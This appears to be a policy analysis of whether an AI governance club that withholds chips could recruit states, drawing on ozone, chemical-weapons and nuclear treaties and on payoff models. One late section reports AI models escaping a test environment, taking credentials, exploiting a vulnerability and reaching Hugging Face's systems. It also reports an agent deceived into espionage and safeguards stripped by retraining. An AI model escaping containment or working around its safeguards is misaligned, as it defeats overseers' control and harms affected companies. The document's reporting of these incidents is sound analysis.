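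Electronics makers used CFCs mainly as a cleaning solvent, so most of their products contained none. The threat to those exports came largely from a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which members gave up as unworkable in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. If the threat persuaded South Korea, it worked because nobody yet knew that members could not carry it out. Trager and colleagues' proposal to refuse goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions has the same weakness, since a customs officer cannot tell whether an AI model helped to design a car.

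Aid explains less of South Korea's decision. Early estimates put its costs far above the aid it could expect, and it later agreed not to draw on the treaty's fund.

China and India joined for other reasons. Both had large home markets and could have made their own CFCs. At American prices, all the CFCs and halons that China used in 1986 were worth perhaps $65 million, or about 0.02 percent of its economic output. Both countries said they would join only if rich members helped pay for the switch to substitutes. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of meeting their obligations. They set aside $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million once China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

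The fund reduced C, the net cost of joining, to little or nothing for most developing countries. Barrett thinks the fund extended the treaty's reach to poorer states, but he doubts that payments alone can solve the free-rider problem, because someone still has to make the rich countries keep paying.

According to the OECD, some countries rapidly acquired the capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation from the fund for giving them up. A club that paid states not to run large AI clusters could likewise encourage them to build some first.

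Cheap substitutes also lowered C. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. Other companies insisted that replacing CFCs would be slow and expensive, but many of them saved money in the end. The low cost of substitutes probably did more to help members bring their deadlines forward than to recruit the first members, who did not yet know how cheap the change would be.

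Customers were also moving away from CFCs on their own. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before any ban on such products took effect, while Chinese manufacturers that had stopped using CFCs exported more. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the bans, the fund and the other reasons for joining. But it suggests that the fund brought in China and India, and that the bans then made staying out unattractive for almost everyone else.

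Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries opening up to trade also tended to ratify later amendments faster. This fits Barrett's account, although governments that favour trade may favour treaties too. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling, includes another ban on trade with nonmembers. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* says this design makes it in every country's interest to ratify. But most countries have already ratified, and the ban does not start until 2033, so they must also have had other motives.

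### Chemicals that outsiders cannot buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on April 29, 1997, bans the production and use of chemical weapons. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules based on how easily they can become weapons and how much industry uses them.

Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and ballpoint ink. For the treaty's first three years, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to nonmembers only with a certificate from the buyer's government promising peaceful use. Since April 29, 2000, members have been barred from selling these chemicals to nonmembers or buying them from nonmembers. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large volumes, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was used as a poison gas in the First World War. Members can still sell these to nonmembers with a certificate. The treaty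 required members to consider stricter rules after five years, but they never agreed on a ban.

The coming restrictions gave the American chemical industry a reason to campaign for the treaty. Its main trade association warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was about 1 percent of American chemical exports and less than 0.01 percent of national output. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

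C was also low, because a 1985 law already required the United States to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The trade rules therefore probably helped to settle a close political argument, but they did not persuade a government to give up weapons it wanted to keep. They may have worked mainly by giving a well-organised industry a reason to support joining. Companies that want better chips might similarly support joining an AI club, but in China such demand has not stopped the government from restricting imports.

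The Chemical Weapons Convention grew from about 130 to about 140 members in 2000, when its ban on supplying Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members began. That is too small an increase to show much about the ban's effect. Israel, which has a large chemical industry, signed in 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack. For these governments, security mattered more than access to a few chemicals.

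Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so its companies lost access to Schedule 2 chemicals whatever they did. An AI agreement could not treat Taiwan this way because it would need TSMC's cooperation. The agreement would need a clause like the one in the Montreal Protocol that allowed Colombia to be judged by its conduct, but worded to include governments that cannot sign.

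### Nuclear fuel in return for inspections

Nuclear exporters began with bilateral deals. From the mid-1950s the United States offered other countries research reactors and fuel if they promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspections under these deals. The inspections and their accounting rules are known as safeguards.

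The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to put their nuclear material under safeguards. Members may supply a country outside the treaty only if safeguards cover what they send. At first, such a country could import a safeguarded reactor and still make bombs in another building.

In 1974 India showed how weak this was by testing a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common rules for sales. In 1992 the group adopted a much stricter condition. With few exceptions, a state without recognised nuclear weapons could buy reactors and fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

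Pressure from suppliers may have helped persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full nuclear safeguards. West Germany, an important supplier to both, announced in 1990 that it would require such safeguards for new contracts, and the two countries accepted them in 1991. But both had recently replaced military governments with civilian ones and were ending their rivalry, which made a bomb less attractive. Most other NPT members had no weapons programme to give up and no significant nuclear industry that a cutoff could harm.

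India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have had to give up its nuclear weapons, while its rival China could keep its own. Nuclear power supplied only about 3 percent of India's electricity, and India had learned to build its own reactors. But it was short of uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at only about half capacity.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and eight reactors that inspectors could not enter. Within about four years, its reactors were running at almost 80 percent of capacity, thanks to imported uranium and new mines at home.

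In return for the exemption, more of India's reactors came under inspection. But the suppliers gave up the demand they had withheld supplies to enforce, largely because Washington wanted India as a partner and a customer. India then faced almost no penalty for staying outside the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get one, but China sold it more reactors anyway.

### What the successes had in common

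| Case | What members withheld | Importance to the outsider | Cost of joining | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Montreal Protocol | CFCs, and possibly access to export markets | Electronics exports of 5 to 6 percent of output | Replacing CFCs, with extra time | Its own CFCs, but no equally large export markets | Joined in 1992 |
| China, Montreal Protocol | The same | CFCs and halons worth about 0.02 percent of output, plus some exports | Replacing CFCs, mostly at others' expense | Its own CFCs | Joined in 1991, once members had promised funding |
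| United States, Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | Under 0.01 percent of output | Inspections, and destroying weapons it already planned to destroy | Other customers for some of the exports | Joined in 1997 |
| India, NPT | Nuclear fuel and technology | About 3 percent of electricity | Giving up nuclear weapons | Its own reactors and limited uranium | Stayed out, and gained supply in 2008 |

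The states that joined had a low C, because they had already decided to give up the banned activity, could replace it cheaply or had someone else to pay. The size of the penalty does not explain who joined. The United States joined although it stood to lose very little by staying out, while India put up with a fuel shortage for years rather than join.

An AI agreement that regulated only frontier developers would meet this condition for most countries as easily as the Montreal Protocol did. For the United States and China, it would be more like the NPT, especially if it required them to stop building more capable models. Both governments see such models as a source of national power, and no safer substitute offers the same power.

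Substitutes also have different effects in the two cases. A refrigerator maker that found a replacement for CFCs no longer needed what the treaty banned, so C fell. A country that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's can keep doing what an AI agreement would restrict, so P falls instead.

Producers also had more to gain from the Montreal Protocol than chipmakers would from an AI agreement. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were in the best position to develop the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. Nvidia would have nothing else to sell to a country that the agreement's members had cut off.

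Each new member of an AI club would also add much less pressure on outsiders than each new member did under the Montreal bans. Every country that joined that treaty closed another market to outsiders, whether or not it made any CFCs. If an AI club only withholds inputs, a new member that makes no chips and rents out no computing capacity adds almost nothing to the penalty on outsiders, apart from closing a route for smugglers. The club could recreate the Montreal effect by also taxing or refusing outsiders' exports, as Nordhaus proposed for climate.

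An AI club would have a clear advantage in withholding chips, because advanced chips take much longer to replace than CFCs. South Korea could expand its own CFC production within a year or two. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a supplier can keep physical hardware from a buyer much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. But this advantage would matter most against states that had little reason to refuse the club's terms.

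## When is staying out worth more than the denied inputs?

India endured years of uranium shortage because it valued its bombs more than the fuel. A government could see a frontier AI programme in the same way. The participation condition used so far has no separate place for this, so it needs another term:

P + G ≥ C + S

S is the value a state puts on keeping its own unrestricted frontier programme, counting only what it could build without the club's inputs. C now covers the other burdens of membership, such as inspections. If an agreement only requires developers to test their models, S is close to zero. If it caps training runs, S can be larger than everything else in the condition.

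### Why higher stakes do not settle the matter

The more AI matters, the more it hurts to lose access to it. But a state's own programme also becomes more valuable. If AI becomes k times as important and the other terms stay the same, a state joins when

k(P − S) ≥ C − G

Higher stakes therefore draw in a state whose P is larger than its S, and push away one whose S is larger.

Whether staying out is worth more than the denied inputs depends heavily on what members may do with AI. Suppose that, outside the club, a country's own chips and models would bring it $20 billion a year from everyday uses and $15 billion from a frontier programme. If members must give up that programme but gain $80 billion from otherwise free use of the club's inputs, P is $60 billion and S is $15 billion, so the country joins as long as C is below $45 billion. If stricter rules cut members' gain to $30 billion, P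 falls to $10 billion, which is $5 billion less than S, and the country stays out even if inspections cost nothing. If AI became twice as important, doubling all these benefits, the margin for joining under the looser rules would rise from $45 billion to $90 billion, while the shortfall under the stricter rules would grow from $5 billion to $10 billion.

Strict rules in an AI agreement act like the $100 carbon price in Nordhaus's climate club model, at which some countries would rather pay the tariff than join. Unlike that tariff, the penalty for staying out of an AI agreement grows as AI becomes more valuable, because outsiders are denied chips, cloud and models. But the larger penalty encourages countries to join only if members share in AI's value.

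Scher and colleagues accept that members would forgo useful capabilities under their halt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests also penalising nonmembers by banning imports of their AI services. Like a tariff, the ban would reduce what an outsider could earn from its own programme.

### Three kinds of state

The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars a year, and leave out G.

| State | P | C | S | Result | Result if AI matters three times as much |
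|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with no frontier programme | 10 | 1 | 0 | Joins, with 9 to spare | Joins, with 29 to spare |
| Middle power with chip or model ambitions | 20 | 4 | 10 | Joins, with 6 to spare | Joins, with 26 to spare |
| Rival great power with its own supply | 60 | 20 | 150 | Stays out, 110 short | Stays out, 290 short |

The importer has nothing to protect, so even a leaky penalty may be enough.

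The middle power is harder to predict. Its developers probably train on the club's chips, so refusing to join would not save their programme, and S is small. But if the government is building a chip industry, or can get chips from a rival supplier, it might put S at 20. The state would then stay out, because the penalty would be 4 too small to make it join. The shortfall would still be 4 if AI mattered three times as much, because P and S would rise by the same amount.

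For the great power, much of S may come from fear of falling behind. Suppose that 120 of the 150 is the value of keeping up with a rival that continues to develop AI. If the rival verifiably halts too, S falls to 30, which is 10 below the point where staying out becomes worthwhile, and the state joins. But even a one-in-five chance that the rival is cheating adds 24 to S, and the state stays out. It needs to be about 92 percent sure that the rival has halted, so inspections may do more to persuade it to join than withholding chips.

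The club could also reduce S by making a forbidden programme less likely to succeed. If a programme would be worth 150 but has a two-in-three chance of being stopped, its expected value is 50. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. The team's proposed response escalates from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware, by which point the club is relying on force rather than withheld supplies.

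### When would an agreement between rivals hold?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that have agreed to restrict AI. The paper is about chips with a secure processor that can prove how someone has used them or block forbidden uses. Each power can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, and once one detects cheating, both race.

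Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each power. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that does not, the agreement holds when

W(1 − d)q < 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If W rises to 2, that threshold drops to 56 percent, and if d also rises to 33 percent, it goes back up to about 75 percent. Higher stakes therefore raise S if they mean more power for the winner, but lower it if they mean a more dangerous race.

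The same comparison applies to joining, except that one side may start ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. But if W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, racing would be worth 1.08 to that leader, so it would stay out. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the weaker side offered concessions.

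The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this. If defeat were worth 0.4, cheating would be worth 1.05 instead of 0.95 to a power with a 70 percent chance of winning, and the agreement would fail.

### Growing compute shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two countries could last. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, and each country's compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it began.

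At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its six-month lag because it initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, and has less to copy as it gets closer. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months, although neither country's models would have changed.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time, but 1.0 if the other country discovers the programme and restarts its own. The expected gain from cheating disappears once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. As the time available for discovery shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to reach that chance, and each has to pay for it.

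| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, cooperating is worth less than racing. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would make any agreement impossible. Near-equal rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

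Greater danger does not reliably sustain the agreement either. In a scenario Gan uses, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart after discovering a breakout, so its threat to respond is not credible. After six months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

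Gan does not include a penalty for staying out, but adding one to the first example shows its effect. If losing the club's inputs cuts the follower's payoff for racing from 1.0 to 0.7, cheating and refusing to join both become less attractive, and the agreement lasts until about month 23. A penalty above 0.4 would backfire because racing would then be worth less to the follower than waiting, which is worth 0.6. The follower would wait rather than restart if the leader cheated, so the leader could cheat without fear of a response.

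The reward for joining can also weaken the agreement. In Gan's model, if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last date at which cooperation works moves from month 18.9 to 10.9. A club that attracts a rival by selling it many chips would similarly have less time to respond if the rival broke out. Keeping those chips in monitored data centres would reduce this danger, but also make them less valuable to the rival.

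Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the speed of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in its simulation of AI development, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still reach the most advanced level first.

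### Nuclear sanctions worked best before a programme began

The closest evidence on whether an economic threat can outweigh S comes from nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examines whether states that depended more on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. It combines an analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

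Sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way, but the threat of them deterred dependent states from starting one. Afterwards, only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" pursued the bomb, so the United States mostly imposed sanctions on the states least likely to give in.

Miller extended this work in a 2018 book, reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). By his count, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a programme had started. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, but they had begun them before Congress acted and had not expected sanctions.

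The reviewers broadly accept that the threat worked, but two of them question how much of its success was due to the United States. Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time. Andrew Coe argues that American pressure might have failed if the Soviet Union had not also held back its own allies. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Miller's result holds whether or not he accounts for membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

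Coe also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that France and Pakistan did not respond to rewards because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. If an AI club supplies an outsider for unrelated reasons, offering those supplies as a reward for joining will fail in the same way.

An AI club should therefore be most likely to succeed with states that depend on its members and have not yet built a frontier programme. China has a programme and much of its own supply, so it more closely resembles the states that sanctions failed to stop. Even for dependent states, denying AI inputs would probably do less than Miller's evidence suggests. His measure of dependence includes trade, aid and American troops, so a government that defied Washington risked far more than its supply of one technology. A frontier AI company, unlike a bomb, might also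 earn income, which gives a state another reason to keep it.

### G42 gave up Huawei for American chips

The threat of losing American technology has already changed how at least one AI company behaves. G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, used servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei. In 2023 it reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024).

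That December, chief executive Peng Xiao announced that G42 would stop buying Huawei hardware. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted to protect G42's relationships with American companies. "We cannot work with both sides," he said.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The deal included an assurance agreement between the US and UAE governments, which the Middle East Institute describes as the "first of its kind". A White House adviser later welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reports that the United States then let Microsoft send advanced chips to its own facility in the UAE.

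Conditional denial worked on G42, though the threat may not have been the only reason the company switched from Huawei's chips to American ones. A G42 executive said the company had begun talking to Microsoft at the end of 2022 about replacing its technology, according to DIGITIMES. G42 also had a commercial reason to switch, because American chips were better than Huawei's.

G42 gave up a supplier but kept its AI programme. American chips made that programme more ambitious, so S was close to zero. The case shows that access to chips can secure a middle power's loyalty, but not that it can persuade one to hold back in developing AI.

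### What the Gulf and Southeast Asian deals required

Later deals followed the same pattern. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to guard against chip diversion, align its national security rules with American ones, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

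In July 2026 Washington went further for the UAE. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* sets out who could receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- Eight American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days. After that, they must become American companies or apply for approval.
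- Other UAE companies that BIS approves case by case, partly on their record of compliance.

The UAE earned this treatment largely through actions unrelated to AI. It had carried out dozens of air strikes against Iran alongside the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. G42's owner had led a $500 million investment in a cryptocurrency company recently founded by the Trump family. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, but the White House denied any conflict. The Commerce Department gave its reasons as trade, investment and cooperation against Iran, according to Khaleej Times' *US loosens export controls of some military items, AI chips* (2026).

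These exchanges make it harder for a club to use the same chips to reward safety commitments. A state that can get the chips by fighting a common enemy or investing abroad loses less by refusing inspections, and its P falls.

In Southeast Asia, the United States used the threat of tariffs instead. In an October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, the United States kept its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent, rather than the 25 percent it had threatened, and exempted some products. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. This was closer to Nordhaus's method than anything in the Gulf, because the penalty applied to most of what a country sold. But the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the threat in February 2026, which left Malaysia with less reason to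 keep its promises.

None of these deals limited training runs or required safety tests, so they show only that states will trade loyalty, investment or stricter customs checks for chips or lower tariffs.

### What if leaders doubt the stakes?

All this assumes that governments see frontier AI as a source of national power, but many may see it as an ordinary useful technology. A leader who accepts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 percent in ten years would put a low value on both P and S. The decision would then depend mainly on C and on ordinary economic losses, and a modest tariff might be more persuasive than the loss of chips.

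Recent bargaining gives this view some support. The UAE sought American chips to diversify its economy, according to Hindustan Times, and Malaysia made its promises in order to protect its exports. Uzbekistan wants American chips and cheap Chinese models, and has shown little interest in which great power wins a race. China is harder to explain this way, because it has turned away chips that its own companies wanted to buy. Its leaders appear to value an independent supply enough to accept a considerable economic loss.

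Doubt about the stakes of AI makes other states easier to recruit, but if the club's founders also expect little from AI, they have no strong reason to give up chip sales or pay for inspections.

Leaders can also change their minds after joining. A state that signed to avoid a tariff might later decide that frontier AI will determine the balance of power, and by then it could have a large stock of the club's chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's agreement would require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. A state leaving in order to use those clusters would have a strong reason to refuse.

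## Does excluding states make AI safer or more dangerous?

A country that stays out of Nordhaus's climate club pays the tariff but goes on emitting about as much as before. Withholding chips, cloud and models, by contrast, changes what an outsider can build. Even if this persuades no country to join, it could make the world safer by stopping a dangerous project, or more dangerous by driving that project into secrecy.

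Whether exclusion makes members safer also affects whether the club would carry out its threat. Members give up sales when they exclude a state. They gain something in return if exclusion makes them safer, but if it puts them at greater risk, they lose both sales and safety.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

Scher and colleagues make the most demanding case for exclusion. Under their draft agreement, only members may own chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. With superintelligence, they argue, even one such failure would threaten everyone.

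Having fewer developers reduces risk only if the remaining ones do not become much more dangerous. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Suppose each of seven excluded developers has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If losing access to chips, cloud and models makes four of them give up and the other three carry on as before, the combined risk falls from 6.8 to 3.0 percent a year. But if the other three cut corners or hide their work from inspectors, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once each one's risk reaches about 2.3 percent a year.

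These figures are invented, and they treat the developers' accidents as independent. If all developers use similar methods that fail at about the same level of capability, a single remaining developer is enough to cause the disaster, and removing the other six would mostly delay it.

Exclusion also does nothing about the risks from developers in member states. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta said that its AI had hacked another company.

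Woodward and Rogoyski blame the OpenAI incident on the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test, not on any intention of the models. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain AI. The incidents show that a club needs strict rules for its own members, whatever it withholds from others. They do not establish that American laboratories are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because the comparison leaves out any accidents that companies keep secret.

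### What would members do with a longer lead?

Supporters of chip controls see a longer lead as time for safety work, because a developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first. The same delay would put a developer behind if its lead were only four months, the average gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends that the United States preserve its compute advantage for as long as possible.

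Leading companies appear to be more cautious when they have a larger lead. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This suggests that a longer lead would make a pause more likely. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, although an accident prompted that pause.

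But companies don't have to use their lead this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading American companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that abandon oversight to get ahead accept permanent risks for temporary benefits. This objection applies more to a country that excludes its rivals in order to race than to a club that makes its members slow down.

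*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the dangers of several possible futures. It rates a US government project to build advanced AI first as low risk for misuse by malicious actors, but high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. It rates an internationally coordinated halt as low risk for misuse, loss of control and war, and medium risk for authoritarian rule. Both futures could involve withholding chips from other countries. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but they show that even strong supporters of withholding chips do not expect that alone to make AI safe.

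### Attackers get in while defenders stay out

Denying compute makes some misuse harder, such as training a model for cyberattacks or running thousands of copies of one, but it is less effective when an attacker can rent what it needs under a false identity. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, but the operators used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model it was doing defensive testing.

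Defenders may have more trouble than attackers getting around an exclusion, because a hospital or power company is less willing to lie about who it is. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used SQLite database in time for developers to fix it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state without access to the best models could lose defensive tools like this while its enemies can still attack almost as well.

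Hosted access benefits the club too. Anthropic detected the campaign because it ran on the company's own service, and nobody would be able to monitor an open-weight model on a private server in the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack worked on both open-weight and hosted models, but a hosting company can watch for such retraining and close the account.

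### Can inspectors count the chips?

The MIRI agreement would move all clusters of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Concentrating chips in a few places also makes it easier to disable them if a member breaks the rules.

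Withholding chips supports this plan by limiting how many end up outside those facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that export controls are one of the few tools that can prevent a dangerous build-up of compute. A country that never received chips also has none to hide from the intelligence gathering and challenge inspections that the MIRI agreement would use to look for undeclared ones.

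But the controls have to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If China later joined an agreement, those chips would probably be the hardest to find, because their owners have already taken steps to hide them.

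Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. By that standard, a chip ban that halves an outside state's compute but leads it to hide the rest could be worse than selling it twice as many chips in data centres open to inspectors.

Domestic supply chains create a similar problem. RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026) argues that American restrictions have encouraged parallel supply chains outside American influence. Belfield, who supports withholding chips, concedes that doing so encourages smuggling, domestic supply chains and methods that need less compute. The club also loses leverage in an emergency, because it can't switch off a dangerous project running on Huawei's chips as it could one running on rented chips.

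Gomes makes the broadest version of this argument. He expects activity to move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private computers when governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative. He cites the smuggling cases and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions increase the total amount of unsupervised AI. If the United States sold China chips with no conditions, nobody would inspect those chips either. Gomes's argument is much stronger against a club that refuses to sell chips even to buyers who would accept inspections.

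Counting chips will also become less useful if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A cluster of 16 H100s would now take about two years to reach their agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Their agreement restricts research for this reason, but the restriction would not bind outsiders, whose discoveries could spread to everyone.

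### How excluded developers handle safety

China offers the only substantial evidence of how developers handle safety when governments deny them chips. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not publish the results. The original commitments also appear in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), according to China Daily.

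Chinese models have had mixed results in safety tests. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has not named the models in most of the results it has reported. When American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

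Chinese institutions also pay less attention to loss of control, the danger that worries MIRI most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety tests to cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

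Chinese critics of the US controls say that exclusion makes AI more dangerous. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of meetings around China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority. Several people told Asia Society's researchers that the US restrictions leave those labs with less compute for testing.

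The claim is plausible, since a company short of chips may cut testing before it cuts training. But it comes from people who want the restrictions lifted, and a laboratory with twice as many chips might use nearly all the extra ones to train a more dangerous model. Chinese regulators also focus mainly on whether AI follows state content rules, which more chips would not change. The companies' commitments and CAICT's tests expanded while the controls were in force, so exclusion has not prevented progress.

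Excluded developers may also publish more of their models. A company without enough chips to serve the world can release the weights and let others run them on their own computers. Chatham House argues that limits on computing power did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap open-weight model. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, emphasises that others can then retrain the model to get around its safeguards. But companies also publish weights to attract users and undercut competitors, and Meta pioneered the practice with unrestricted access to American chips.

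### Safety contacts under export controls

Safety researchers in rival countries can warn each other about new dangers and compare tests, but exclusion may make them less willing to do so. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends chip controls as a way to reduce existential risk, but accepts that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help design them. The Asia Society found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main complaint of the people it met.

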